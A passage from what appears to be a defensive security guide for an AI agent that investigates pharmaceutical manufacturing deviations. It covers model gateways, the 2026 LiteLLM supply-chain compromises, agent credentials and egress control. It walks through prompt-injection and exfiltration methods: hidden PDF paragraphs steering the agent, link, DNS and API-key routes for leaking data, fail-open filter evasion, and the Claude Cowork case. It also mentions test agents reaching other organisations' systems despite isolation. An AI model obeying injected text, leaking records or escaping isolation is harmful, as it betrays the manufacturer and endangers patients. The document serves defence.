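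Redaction works well for passwords and personal data. The gateway can replace an operator's name with a placeholder and restore the name in the response. Redaction works poorly for trade secrets because the model needs the process data that contains them. For example, it can't help investigate a moisture problem without the drying temperature and the yield. The company therefore has to decide whether the provider may receive process data at all.

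Inspecting the response delays it. Many models send their answer a few words at a time, so a gateway that checks complete tool calls has to hold each one back until the last piece arrives. A person chatting with an assistant would notice the delay, but it hardly matters for an agent that spends an hour on a report.

Gateway logs can contain secrets that nobody meant to store. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes put a user's access token for the code-hosting service GitHub into a response. A gateway that logs full responses would keep a copy of that token. The gateway should remove secrets before it writes the log, and the company should restrict access to the log as tightly as access to the records it contains.

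### What the gateway cannot see or stop

Traffic bypasses the gateway when a developer tests a script with their own provider key, or when a contractor installs a coding assistant that connects directly to its vendor. To prevent this, the company can block every machine except the gateway from reaching the AI providers' addresses. It can also stop issuing provider keys to individuals and, where the provider allows it, make the company's keys valid only from the gateway's network address.

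Personal accounts are a different problem because they require no company key. An analyst who wants help with a paragraph might paste a deviation record into a chatbot he uses at home. The network proxy can block consumer chatbots on company laptops, and some business AI services let a proxy restrict sign-in to company accounts. Neither measure works on the analyst's own phone. Training helps, but an approved assistant that is good enough to use probably helps more, because it removes most of the reason to use a personal account.

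AI features inside purchased software are the easiest route to overlook. If the vendor of a cloud-based quality system adds a button that summarises deviations, the records go from the vendor's cloud to a model provider without crossing the manufacturer's network, so no technical control in the factory can stop them. The contract should oblige the vendor to name its model providers, announce new AI features in advance and deliver them switched off. Someone at the manufacturer also has to read the release notes and put such features through change control.

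A harmful request can also look normal as it passes through the gateway. If an agent follows the injected instruction to email a batch comparison to a false contact at the supplier, it still authenticates correctly and uses an approved model, the prompt contains no passwords, and the response proposes a tool that the agent is allowed to use. The gateway cannot detect from this exchange that the investigation never required the comparison. Limits on tools and destinations, and human approval of sensitive actions, must therefore cover this case.

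### Failing open and failing closed

When a gateway or one of its filters stops working, it can fail open and let traffic through unchecked, or fail closed and block it. Failing open keeps people working, but an attacker can exploit it. If a filter that fails open times out after ten seconds, a supplier PDF with thousands of pages might exceed that limit, and a paragraph hidden in it would then reach the model uninspected.

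Failing closed causes little disruption for the deviation agent, because investigations usually take days or weeks and people can write the report by hand. The company needs a manual procedure for outages and staff who still know how to follow it.

Choosing between failing closed and failing open is harder when production waits for the model. If a one-hour outage would spoil a batch, failing closed would lose the product, while failing open would put unchecked output into a process that affects patients. Draft Annex 22 excludes language models from critical applications, so a line that cannot run without one probably has a design problem that neither setting would fix. For less critical work, a second copy of the gateway with the same rules improves availability without letting traffic bypass the checks.

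The gateway does not have to respond to every failure in the same way. If the log store is unreachable, the gateway can keep entries on a local disk and stop only when space runs low. Automatic fallback to another model deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the service appears healthy even though the request has gone to a model outside the validated configuration.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

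A gateway that holds every provider key is also an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM itself through a security tool that its developers used to check their code.

The tool was Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February, when an intruder stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the theft on 1 March, but not all at once, and some stolen ones still worked. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used them to redirect 76 of the 77 release labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. The scanner still produced normal results, so its users saw no sign of trouble.

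LiteLLM's build system then ran a compromised copy of Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three contributing factors. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the build system accepted a new one automatically. All build steps shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived release credentials, including the token for publishing to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The scanner could read the token, and the attackers could then publish as LiteLLM.

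The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, with malware in the gateway's main program file. The malware ran only when software loaded that file. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a startup file that Python runs whenever it starts. Any Python program on the machine could then trigger the malware, even one that never used LiteLLM.

The malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys for remote login and keys for AI providers. OSV's formal advisory, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), adds that the malware tried to obtain further tokens from the cloud platform and to read secrets in Amazon's secrets service. The malware encrypted what it found, sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's, and installed a backdoor that the attackers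 could later use to run other programs.

Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch noticed the malware because a mistake made it start processes without limit and crash machines. He was testing a plugin that had installed LiteLLM indirectly. A manufacturer could have been affected in the same way without running a gateway, because many agent frameworks include LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, and its figure fits the download count better. That count would mean almost 3,000 downloads a minute over 40 minutes, or about 780 a minute over two and a half hours, while the normal rate for all versions together is about 1,700. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed or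 upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check for infection.

Automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so the number of downloads does not show how many organisations were affected. Help Net Security reports two estimates. The security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, and its competitor CloudSEK estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. Hudson Rock's figure relies on data that passed through the attackers' hands, so it depends partly on their claim about what they took. The presence of a company's domain in such an archive also does not prove that anyone entered its systems.

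Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, were unaffected. LiteLLM's developers had pinned the image's dependencies to fixed versions, and the image did not use the compromised PyPI packages. Users who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during those hours without specifying a version received the newest release, which contained malware.

### Later flaws and a second compromise

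After March, BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, paid for an audit, and several reports of ordinary programming flaws followed. One flaw allowed SQL injection, and AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* told users to install version 1.83.7 or later. Another, CVE-2026-42271, let any user with a valid login run commands on the gateway's machine. It was in a feature for previewing an MCP server before saving it (The Hacker News, 2026). In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting this second flaw. The flaw was in the tool gateway, but it exposed the machine that also ran the model gateway.

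Researchers at Check Point described two more flaws in October. One let a user with read-only access take over the gateway (CVE-2026-35029), and the other let any user redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the provider keys (CVE-2026-59823). ITPro reports that version 1.83.9 fixed both, but Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) had announced in *Security Update* that version 1.83.0 fixed the takeover flaw.

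Careless installation made such flaws easier to exploit. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The research also found that an arbitrary token could open a session with the tool gateway, and that a logged-in attacker could use a feature for writing custom guardrails to run code with full control of the machine.

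On 21 October, attackers published another malicious LiteLLM release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository.

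The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. A release normally required approval from an account tied to a device in the office, but that week the company had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve one. The attacker started a release as one engineer and approved it as the other. The release system took its code from a look-alike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, and then signed and published the result.

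The advice that had protected users in March was no longer enough. For about two and a half hours, the official container labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all delivered malware with a valid signature. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 package downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

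### Securing the gateway itself

A signature on a package proves that the publisher's system produced it, and in October the attacker controlled that system. A hash, by contrast, is a short value computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different hash. A manufacturer that tested a gateway image, recorded its hash and installed only that exact image would have escaped both compromises. This also suits GMP, because the quality unit can compare the hash of the running software with the one in the validation record.

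The same applies to the packages a company uses to build its own gateway. PyPI recommends using a lock file with hashes as well as version numbers, and waiting, for instance, three days before installing any new release. In both attacks, PyPI or LiteLLM withdrew the malicious packages within hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough.

Pinning can leave a company with unpatched security flaws. In March, LiteLLM's developers suggested version 1.82.6 as a safe choice. A company that pinned it and never updated it would have avoided the malware but kept both the SQL injection flaw and the one that attackers were exploiting by June. Change control therefore needs a fast route for security fixes, with a short set of tests that staff can finish in about a day. PyPI likewise advises exempting urgent fixes from the waiting period.

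Provider keys should stay outside the gateway process. Both malicious releases searched the places where programs commonly keep secrets, such as configuration files and environment variables. Moving the keys to a vault does little if the gateway's machine has standing permission to read it. The March malware tried to query Amazon's secrets service with whatever credentials it found. A credential broker can instead add the key after a request leaves the gateway. An intruder could still send requests through the broker while controlling the gateway, but could not steal the key.

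Separate gateways limit how far an intruder can get. If the deviation agent handles batch records through the same gateway that thousands of employees use for a general chat assistant, an attacker could use any of those employees' accounts to exploit a flaw such as CVE-2026-35029. A gateway for GMP work should have its own machine, database, administrators and provider keys, and its administration page should not be reachable from the internet. The model and tool gateways should also be separate, at least where the tools can write to quality records. Every additional gateway needs patches and validation, so one gateway per risk level is more realistic than one per agent.

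The gateway also needs restrictions on its own outbound traffic. It has to reach a few AI providers, its log store and little else. Allowing only those exact addresses would have stopped the March malware from sending stolen keys to its look-alike domain. Looser rules would have given weaker protection. The March backdoor contacted a domain containing the name of Checkmarx, a real security company, and Trend Micro interprets this as an attempt to get past allowlists. In October, one component fetched its instructions from a file on GitHub, a site that many companies permit everywhere. A production gateway does not need access to GitHub, because staff can download and test its updates on another machine.

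## Agent identities and credentials

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access to something and uses that access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where the company also kept its billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

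A supplier cannot open the manufacturer's deviation records, but a hidden paragraph in the supplier's certificate can make the manufacturer's deviation agent search them. The quality system checks the agent's account, finds it valid and returns the records. Nobody has stolen a password or broken an access rule. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this threat on shared supercomputers and calls it the "hijacked authorized agent". Login checks stop an unknown agent and permissions restrict a malicious one, but a hijacked agent passes both and acts with its user's full rights.

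An attacker can exploit an agent's credential by copying it and using it elsewhere, or by steering the agent into using it. Good credential design can make a copied credential nearly useless, but it can only reduce the damage from steering, by limiting what the agent can access.

### Whose name the agent works under

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use the investigator's own login. The agent can then reach only what she can reach, and the company needs no new accounts. But the agent gets all of her access, including records from other products and perhaps the right to approve a colleague's report, although this investigation needs very little of it. The audit trail also attributes every action to her, so an inspector cannot tell which searches she ran and which the agent ran. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology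 (NIST), treats this as ordinary password sharing and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability.

Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. The audit trail separates the agent's work from hers, the company can switch the agent off without locking anyone out, and the agent's permissions can be narrower than any employee's. However, the agent serves investigators at several sites, so its account needs access to every site's records. An investigator at the packaging site could ask it for a sterile-site record that she has no right to open. If the agent complied, it would be acting as a confused deputy for her, and the audit trail would show only that the agent had read the record.

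With a delegated identity, each request carries the agent's name and the name of the person it is working for, and the quality system allows an action only if both have permission for it. The packaging investigator can no longer reach the sterile site's records through the agent, and the agent cannot approve a report even if she can. NIST recommends this kind of arrangement, in which agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

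When an agent acts on an employee's behalf, the employee's name on a request proves that they started the investigation, but not that they wanted that particular search. Many older quality systems probably also have room for only one user name per audit trail entry. In that case, the tool gateway would have to log both the employee's name and the agent's, with a reference number that lets staff match the gateway's log to the audit trail.

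### Proving identity without a stored password

An agent needs a way to prove its identity. It could use a password stored in a configuration file, but anyone who read the file could then log in as the agent. Workload identity removes the stored password by having trusted software on the machine confirm the identity of a running program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is one standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

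An administrator first records which program, on which machines, may use the name "deviation-agent". When the agent starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE service on its machine. SPIRE checks the machine, then the requesting process, and issues a short-lived certificate or signed token containing the agent's name. The agent presents this credential to other systems and must pass the checks again when the credential expires. The checks don't cover the documents the agent has read. A hijacked agent is still the same program on the same machine, so SPIRE will still issue its credentials.

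Token exchange creates the delegated identity. It extends OAuth, a standard that lets an application into a user's account without the user's password, and its specification is RFC 8693. For the deviation agent it would work as follows:

1. The investigator signs in, and the company's sign-in service issues a token that represents her.
2. The agent's software sends that token to a token service, along with proof of the agent's identity, and asks to read one deviation record.
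3. The token service checks both identities against the company's rules. It issues a new token that names her as the user and the agent as the acting party, works only at the quality system and expires within minutes.
4. The quality system checks the token's signature, destination and expiry time, then returns the record.

The investigator's original token grants broader access than the new one, so the exchange does less to limit the agent if it can read the original. A gateway can make the exchange instead, so that the agent never sees the original token. Permissions in ordinary OAuth tokens also tend to be broad, such as "read deviations". NIST points to the Rich Authorization Requests extension, which lets software request access to as little as a single record, but the quality system must be able to enforce that restriction.

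Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key when it asks for a token. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For every call, the agent signs a short statement with its private key, and the receiving system checks the signature against that fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce the signature unless they also copy the private key from the agent's memory.

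DPoP works only if both the issuer and the receiving system support it. Posta observes in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for cloud software lack such a check. Before relying on DPoP, a manufacturer should ask the vendor of its quality system whether the product verifies DPoP signatures.

### What NIST has published

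The individual standards exist, but people are still working out how to combine them for agents. In a July 2026 proposal, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney claims that no current specification combines them.

NIST has been working on the same gap since February, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. The paper lists standards that could apply, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and invites answers to open questions. These include how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions, how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, and how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what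 it will do. Limiting access should be easier for the deviation agent than for a general office assistant, because investigations follow a written procedure and use the same few kinds of record.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it with ten design principles on 27 October. Under these principles, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and staff should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the log of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle.

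NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example systems from its laboratory. In mid-November, NCCoE was still inviting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American agencies must now use as the term for AI). A manufacturer can cite this work to show an inspector that its design follows NIST's direction, but it cannot yet claim compliance because the guide is not finished.

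### Three ways to broker a credential

A credential broker holds the real keys so that the agent never has to store them. Hartman (2026) compares three ways to build one in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This one is one person's draft and has no formal standing. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, published it on 29 March 2026. It expired on 30 September, and he does not appear to have released a newer version.

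| Model | Who holds what | What a hijacked agent gives an attacker | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy (Model A) | The broker holds the real key, and the agent holds only a session token for the broker | No real key, but use of any call the broker permits | An extra network hop for each call; the broker must understand every system's format; if it fails, all calls stop |
| Short-lived token (Model B) | The broker holds the real key, and the agent holds a temporary token made with it | A token that works until it expires, after seconds or minutes | The target system must support temporary tokens, and may offer only coarse permissions |
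| Wrapped long-lived key (Model C) | The agent holds the real key until the broker has it revoked | Everything the key opens, until revocation | Cheap to build, but the key keeps working if revocation fails |

With a proxy, the agent sends its request without a key. The broker checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to the target system and returns the response. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated environments, uses this method for coding agents. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the agent sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed", which a program outside the isolated environment replaces with the real key. Some settings weaken this protection. One option passes real sign-in tokens to the agent, and a stored key is available to every isolated environment unless the user restricts it to one. A manufacturer would have to check such settings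 during installation and put later changes through change control.

The short-lived token model works well with the large cloud platforms, which already issue temporary credentials. The broker contacts the platform once, and the agent then calls it directly. Hartman recommends this as the primary model and uses the proxy mainly for services that cannot issue temporary tokens or check DPoP signatures.

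Posta argues that most companies should do the reverse. A temporary token is still a usable secret in the memory of a program that an outsider may control, and few services check whether the right program is presenting it. The product he describes is a proxy gateway, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Hartman's own comparison supports it fairly well. Hartman rates the proxy's isolation as the strongest and calls the proxy the best choice for high-security environments.

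For the deviation agent, the proxy seems the better choice. Its main technical drawback is delay, which hardly matters in an investigation that takes days. A quality system bought ten years ago is unlikely to issue temporary tokens for single records, but a proxy in front of it can enforce the same limits. The proxy adds validation work, because it has to interpret the quality system's requests correctly and an update to that system could break it.

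Wrapped keys are hard to justify in pharmaceutical manufacturing. Hartman includes them for old systems with no alternative, but he also says that a proxy works with any system, which leaves only the cases where nobody can build a proxy that can handle the old system's format. For an old laboratory database with a single shared password, it would be safer to export the results to a location the agent can read, so that the agent never needs the password.

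### Separating the decision from the key

In CB4A, the agent submits a request that specifies the system, the action, the record and how many seconds of access it needs. The policy decision point compares the request with the company's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. If it approves the request, it signs the decision and sends it to the credential delivery point, which accepts only signed decisions. The delivery point then takes the real key from an encrypted vault, uses it to create a token and wipes the key from memory.

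Separating the decision point from the delivery point makes sense because the decision point has to process text from an agent that may be hijacked. An attacker who breaks into the decision point with a malformed request will find no keys there. The delivery point handles keys but never takes requests from the agent, so an attacker has far fewer ways to reach it.

Hartman's claim that compromising one component does not yield the other is slightly too strong. An attacker who controlled both the decision point and an agent could approve that agent's requests, and the delivery point would issue the tokens. The attacker would still get only tokens that expire. The long-lived keys would stay in the vault, and a log that neither component can edit would record each token.

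Breaking into the delivery point is worse, because the attacker could copy real keys as the delivery point uses them. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that the short-lived token model cannot remove it. Posta's gateway has a similar problem. Services such as GitHub and Slack do not accept tokens from a company's own sign-in system, so each user has to approve access once in a browser, and the gateway stores the resulting tokens in a database. He proposes encrypting that database so that a separate service has to authorise each decryption. A broker therefore moves the risk from the agent to a smaller target, which the company has to protect better than it protected the agent.

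The agent also gives a reason for each request, but the decision point must ignore it because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. Hartman intends this text only for staff who investigate an incident later, but his design also shows it to the human who approves requests of moderate risk, next to the requested action. The text could mislead the approver, so some risk remains even if developers follow the specification, contrary to Hartman's conclusion. A safer screen would show the approver only facts that the broker has verified.

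If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials. This suits GMP because the agent can never work without leaving a record. In an emergency, two people together can bypass the decision point, for 30 minutes by default. The broker still logs what happens, and a review must follow.

These controls work only if the agent cannot bypass the broker. Hartman requires that the agent have no network route to the vault and no permission to read secrets, and recommends firewall rules that block direct calls to the systems behind the broker. Staff can check for gaps by comparing the quality system's access log with the broker's. Any access that appears only in the quality system's log used a credential obtained outside the broker.

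### A 90-day key and a five-minute token

Suppose the manufacturer's quality system holds 20,000 records. The company could give the deviation agent a key to the whole system and replace the key every 90 days, or the agent could request a token for one deviation record at a time, with each token expiring after five minutes.

| | 90-day key to the whole system | Five-minute token for one record |
|---|---|---|
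| Longest time a thief can use it | 129,600 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Records within reach | 20,000 | 1 |
| Found in an old log after a week | Probably still works | Expired |
| What staff must do after a theft | Notice it and revoke the key | Nothing, for this token |

The key lasts 25,920 times as long and opens 20,000 times as many records. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 518 million, which exaggerates the difference because a thief with the key could probably copy every record within a day and would gain little from the remaining 89 days. For theft of existing records, the number of records a credential opens therefore matters more than how long it lasts.

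A credential's lifetime matters most when someone finds the credential long after it leaked. The master key behind LiteLLM's October compromise had leaked 136 days before an attacker used it, so even a 90-day limit would have stopped that attack. A long-lived credential also exposes records that staff write after the leak, such as the next month's deviation reports.

A token for one record is too narrow for a real investigation, though, because the agent has to find out whether the moisture problem has happened before, which might mean reading 30 earlier deviations. The broker could issue 30 tokens, but if the agent chooses the records, a hijacked agent can request 30 others. Ordinary software should therefore define the set, for instance all deviations from the past two years that involve the same excipient. The agent could then reach 0.15% of the system. An injected request for another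 product's process settings would fail unless that product's records were in the set, but the settings in the 30 permitted records would still be exposed.

Short token lifetimes also do little against an attacker who stays on the agent's machine. An hour of continuous access to one record requires twelve consecutive tokens, and malware on the machine could steal each one as it arrived.

### Misuse of permitted calls

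A broker can prevent an attacker from stealing a secret, but not from misusing calls that the agent has permission to make. In Docker's product, for example, the private keys that developers use to log in to servers and sign code stay outside the isolated environment. Programs inside cannot read or copy a key, but they can request signatures made with it, so an attacker who controls the agent can use the key until the session ends.

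The proxy in front of the quality system has the same weakness, because it adds the key to any permitted request. A hijacked agent could still read the records it is allowed to access and save a draft with a false root cause. The agent is also allowed to email the supplier's address, so an intruder in the supplier's mail system could read whatever the agent sends there.

Biometric Update reports NIST's view that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together: delegation, minimal access, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions made by ordinary, predictable software. Li and colleagues add monitoring while the agent runs. Their system uses the agent's task to set limits, such as which files, tools and destinations the agent may use and how much data it may send, and compares the agent's actions with them. In their own tests, the limits alone detected 75% of attacks.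 Detection reached 100% only when the system also searched for known injection patterns, which an attacker could evade by rewording the injection. The limits also depend on how precisely someone can describe the task. For this agent, reading 30 old deviations and emailing a supplier would be within the limits.

### Accounts and signatures under GMP

The July 2025 draft revision of Annex 11 would require unique personal accounts, least privilege (only the access a job needs) and segregation of duties, which keeps one person from controlling conflicting steps such as writing a report and approving it. Users who are already logged in would have to re-authenticate in full to sign electronically. Readers must infer how these requirements apply to agents.

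A shared service account is the hardest arrangement to defend. If the deviation agent, a training assistant and a nightly data export all use one account, the audit trail cannot show which of them changed a record, or for whom. The record therefore fails the first principle of ALCOA+, that data must be attributable. The account also needs the combined permissions of all three programs, which conflicts with least privilege.

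An agent cannot literally have a "personal" account. The closest equivalent would be a separate account for each agent, with a named employee responsible for it and a delegated identity that shows which investigator started each run. An inspector might still object that a quality record should have a human author. To avoid this objection, the agent could save its draft outside the quality system for the investigator to read and enter under her own account. The entry should state that an AI agent wrote the draft; otherwise, the audit trail would credit her with text she only reviewed.

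Segregation of duties is hard to enforce if an agent uses employees' logins. The same employee may investigate one deviation and approve the report on another, so an agent with her access could approve a report it had drafted for a colleague. Separate accounts for agents prevent this, but they do not guarantee an independent review. If the approver asks a second agent built on the same model to check the report, and both agents read the same supplier PDF, a hidden paragraph in that PDF could mislead both.

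The requirement for full re-authentication is the strongest reason why an agent should be unable to sign. The repeated login is evidence that a particular person was present and meant to sign at that moment. Software with a stored password could pass the login and produce a signature that proves neither. American rules also support this restriction, since 21 CFR 11.100 requires each electronic signature to be unique to one individual. In the Purolea case, FDA also treated approving GMP documents as the quality unit's responsibility, which an agent's signature would not fulfil.

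Telling the agent not to sign is too weak a control, because injected text could override the instruction. The quality system should give the agent's account no signing role, and the broker should refuse any signing request from the agent, even when it is acting for someone who is allowed to sign. Approvers could also sign with a physical security key that they have to touch, which software alone cannot do.

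An attacker could still try to obtain the approver's password through the agent. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent's tools ask the user for information during a task. NIST warns that tools could use it to request passwords, although the protocol advises against using it for sensitive information. A hijacked agent might tell the investigator that her session has expired and ask her to enter her password. The manufacturer should therefore block password requests in the agent's window and teach staff to enter passwords only on the company's sign-in page and the quality system's own signature screen.

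## Controlling where data can go

A broker can keep keys away from the deviation agent, but the agent still holds the text of every record it has opened. An attacker who controls the agent can steal that text without further access to the quality system if they have a way to move it out. Egress, which is any movement of data out of the environment the manufacturer controls, is one of the three conditions for data theft. Ordinary software can restrict it, but only on routes the company knows about.

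### Routes out of the company

| Route | How data leaves | Where the company can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to the model provider | Each request contains the records the agent has read so far | Model gateway and contract |
| Tool call | The agent puts data into the inputs of a tool that another company runs | Tool gateway |
| Email | The message or an attachment contains data | Email tool |
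| Links and images | A web address contains data, and a program requests that address | The program that displays the agent's answer, and the proxy |
| Name lookup | The name that a machine looks up contains data | The company's name server |
| Software download | The request contains data, or the downloaded package contains malware that sends more | An internal store of approved packages |
| Approved service with many customers | The agent uploads data to the attacker's account on a permitted site | A proxy that checks the account |

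An agent can leak private data through a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the whole address a visitor requests, and commonly logs it. An attacker can therefore tell an agent to add private data to the end of an address on the attacker's site. Sometimes nobody has to click the link. The security company PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram preview the links in a message, so the request can go out as soon as the agent's answer appears. A manufacturer whose investigators talk to the agent through such an app should switch link previews off.

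OpenAI's products load a web address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded it, because an address containing newly added private data would not be in a public index. If information from the conversation would go to a third party, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

Name lookups are a less familiar way for data to leave. Before a program connects to a website, it asks a name server for the site's numeric address. The name server can pass the request to the server responsible for that domain, which an attacker may run. A machine that cannot open any web page can therefore still leak data by putting it in the name, if it can look up any name. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a hosting company's isolated machines, explains that if a customer permits only numeric address ranges, even private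 ones, code on the machine can still look up any name and send data that way.

None of these routes has to carry much data. Suppose an attacker wants five process settings from each of 30 old deviations, and each setting takes six characters. The total is 900 characters, which fits into one long web address.

### Default-deny egress, step by step

Under default deny, the network refuses all outbound traffic unless a rule permits it. For the deviation agent, the company could set this up as follows:

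1. Staff put the agent's software, including its PDF reader, in an isolated runtime, such as a small virtual machine with no direct route to the internet or the factory network. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a product that works this way. It blocks ordinary outbound connections without an explicit rule and applies the same policy to name lookups.
2. A firewall lets the machine connect only to the proxy.
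3. The proxy decrypts each request, using a certificate that the machine trusts. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), each isolated machine gets its own temporary certificate authority, whose key the system never shares with other machines.
4. The proxy compares the request with rules on destination, method, account and size. If no rule permits the request, the proxy refuses it.
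5. The proxy logs the refusal with the time, the agent, the investigation, the destination and the rule that applied.

Some products skip the second step and only enter the proxy's address in the agent's settings. *Secure Access Control for AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) warns that code on the machine can ignore such a setting. The paper describes a product, sold by Desai's company, that uses a firewall on the machine and a second network rule outside it, in case an attacker takes over the machine and changes the firewall. The product's proxy also refuses requests to private network addresses. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could use the proxy to reach other systems in the factory.

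Cloudflare suggests opening the network while a machine downloads its software, then closing it before the agent starts work. A manufacturer can go further and build a complete machine image in advance, so the agent never needs to download anything.

The refusal log is unusually informative for this agent, which contacts the same few systems in every investigation. A refused connection therefore means that somebody has changed the software or that something has steered the agent off its task. A general coding assistant would probably produce so many refusals that staff stopped reading them. The log needs careful handling because a refused web address may contain the data that an attacker was trying to send.

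Data can also get around one agent's rules by passing through another agent. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which one hijacked agent leaves data in shared storage and a second agent sends it out. If the deviation agent can write to a folder that a marketing assistant reads, batch data can leave under the marketing assistant's looser rules.

Anthropic reports that access boundaries took most of its engineering effort on agent security and produced many of its most surprising failures. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached other organisations' systems, although the laboratories had intended to isolate them. A manufacturer should therefore try every route in the table from the agent's machine before the agent is used, and again after any change to the network. The results can also support the firewall controls in the draft revision of Annex 11.

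### Why a domain name is too coarse a rule

Many allowlists consist only of domain names. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had such a list, and in January 2026 PromptArmor found a way around it. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list included the domain of Anthropic's programming interface, which customers use to send requests and store files. The attack gave the agent an attacker's key to that interface and had the agent use it to upload the user's files. The files went to an approved domain but were stored in the attacker's account.

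Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that machine, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). A manufacturer can get the same protection from a proxy that overwrites any key in a request with the manufacturer's own, as Docker's does. An upload sent with an attacker's key would then go to the manufacturer's account.

File-sharing sites, code repositories and online forms have the same weakness, since anyone can open an account. Docker warns that allowing access to github.com also allows access to everything users publish there. Patterns that match many domains are worse. One default in Docker's product matches every name ending in googleapis.com, which covers many services besides Google's AI models.

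A proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot be sure which site a request will reach. It can read the site name that the machine sends unencrypted at the start of the connection, but the encrypted request may name a different site on the same infrastructure. Many hosting companies reject requests in which the two names differ, though Vercel states that its firewall does not prevent them by default. A proxy that decrypts the request can replace the name inside it with the approved one.

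Rules can narrow the permission further by restricting the HTTP method. A GET request normally fetches something, and a POST request submits something. One of Cloudflare's examples permits only GET requests, which stops ordinary uploads. It would not stop the 900 characters of process settings, because a GET request can carry them in its address. A GET-only rule therefore protects data only if the destination is trustworthy.

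Path rules restrict the agent to one function of a site, but administrators can easily make mistakes in writing them. In Vercel's product, a request to an approved domain goes through unchanged if it matches no rule, so a rule for one path does not block the others. The administrator has to add a final rule that refuses everything else. A tester who checks only that the permitted request works would not notice if it were missing.

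Size limits prevent bulk theft. A supplier email does not need to exceed a few kilobytes, and a cap of that size would stop the agent from sending a whole set of deviation reports. But size limits are a poor defence for a manufacturer's most valuable data, because a formula can fit into one paragraph.

### Data-loss filters

A data-loss filter reads outgoing content and blocks or flags anything that appears confidential. Companies have long used these filters on email.

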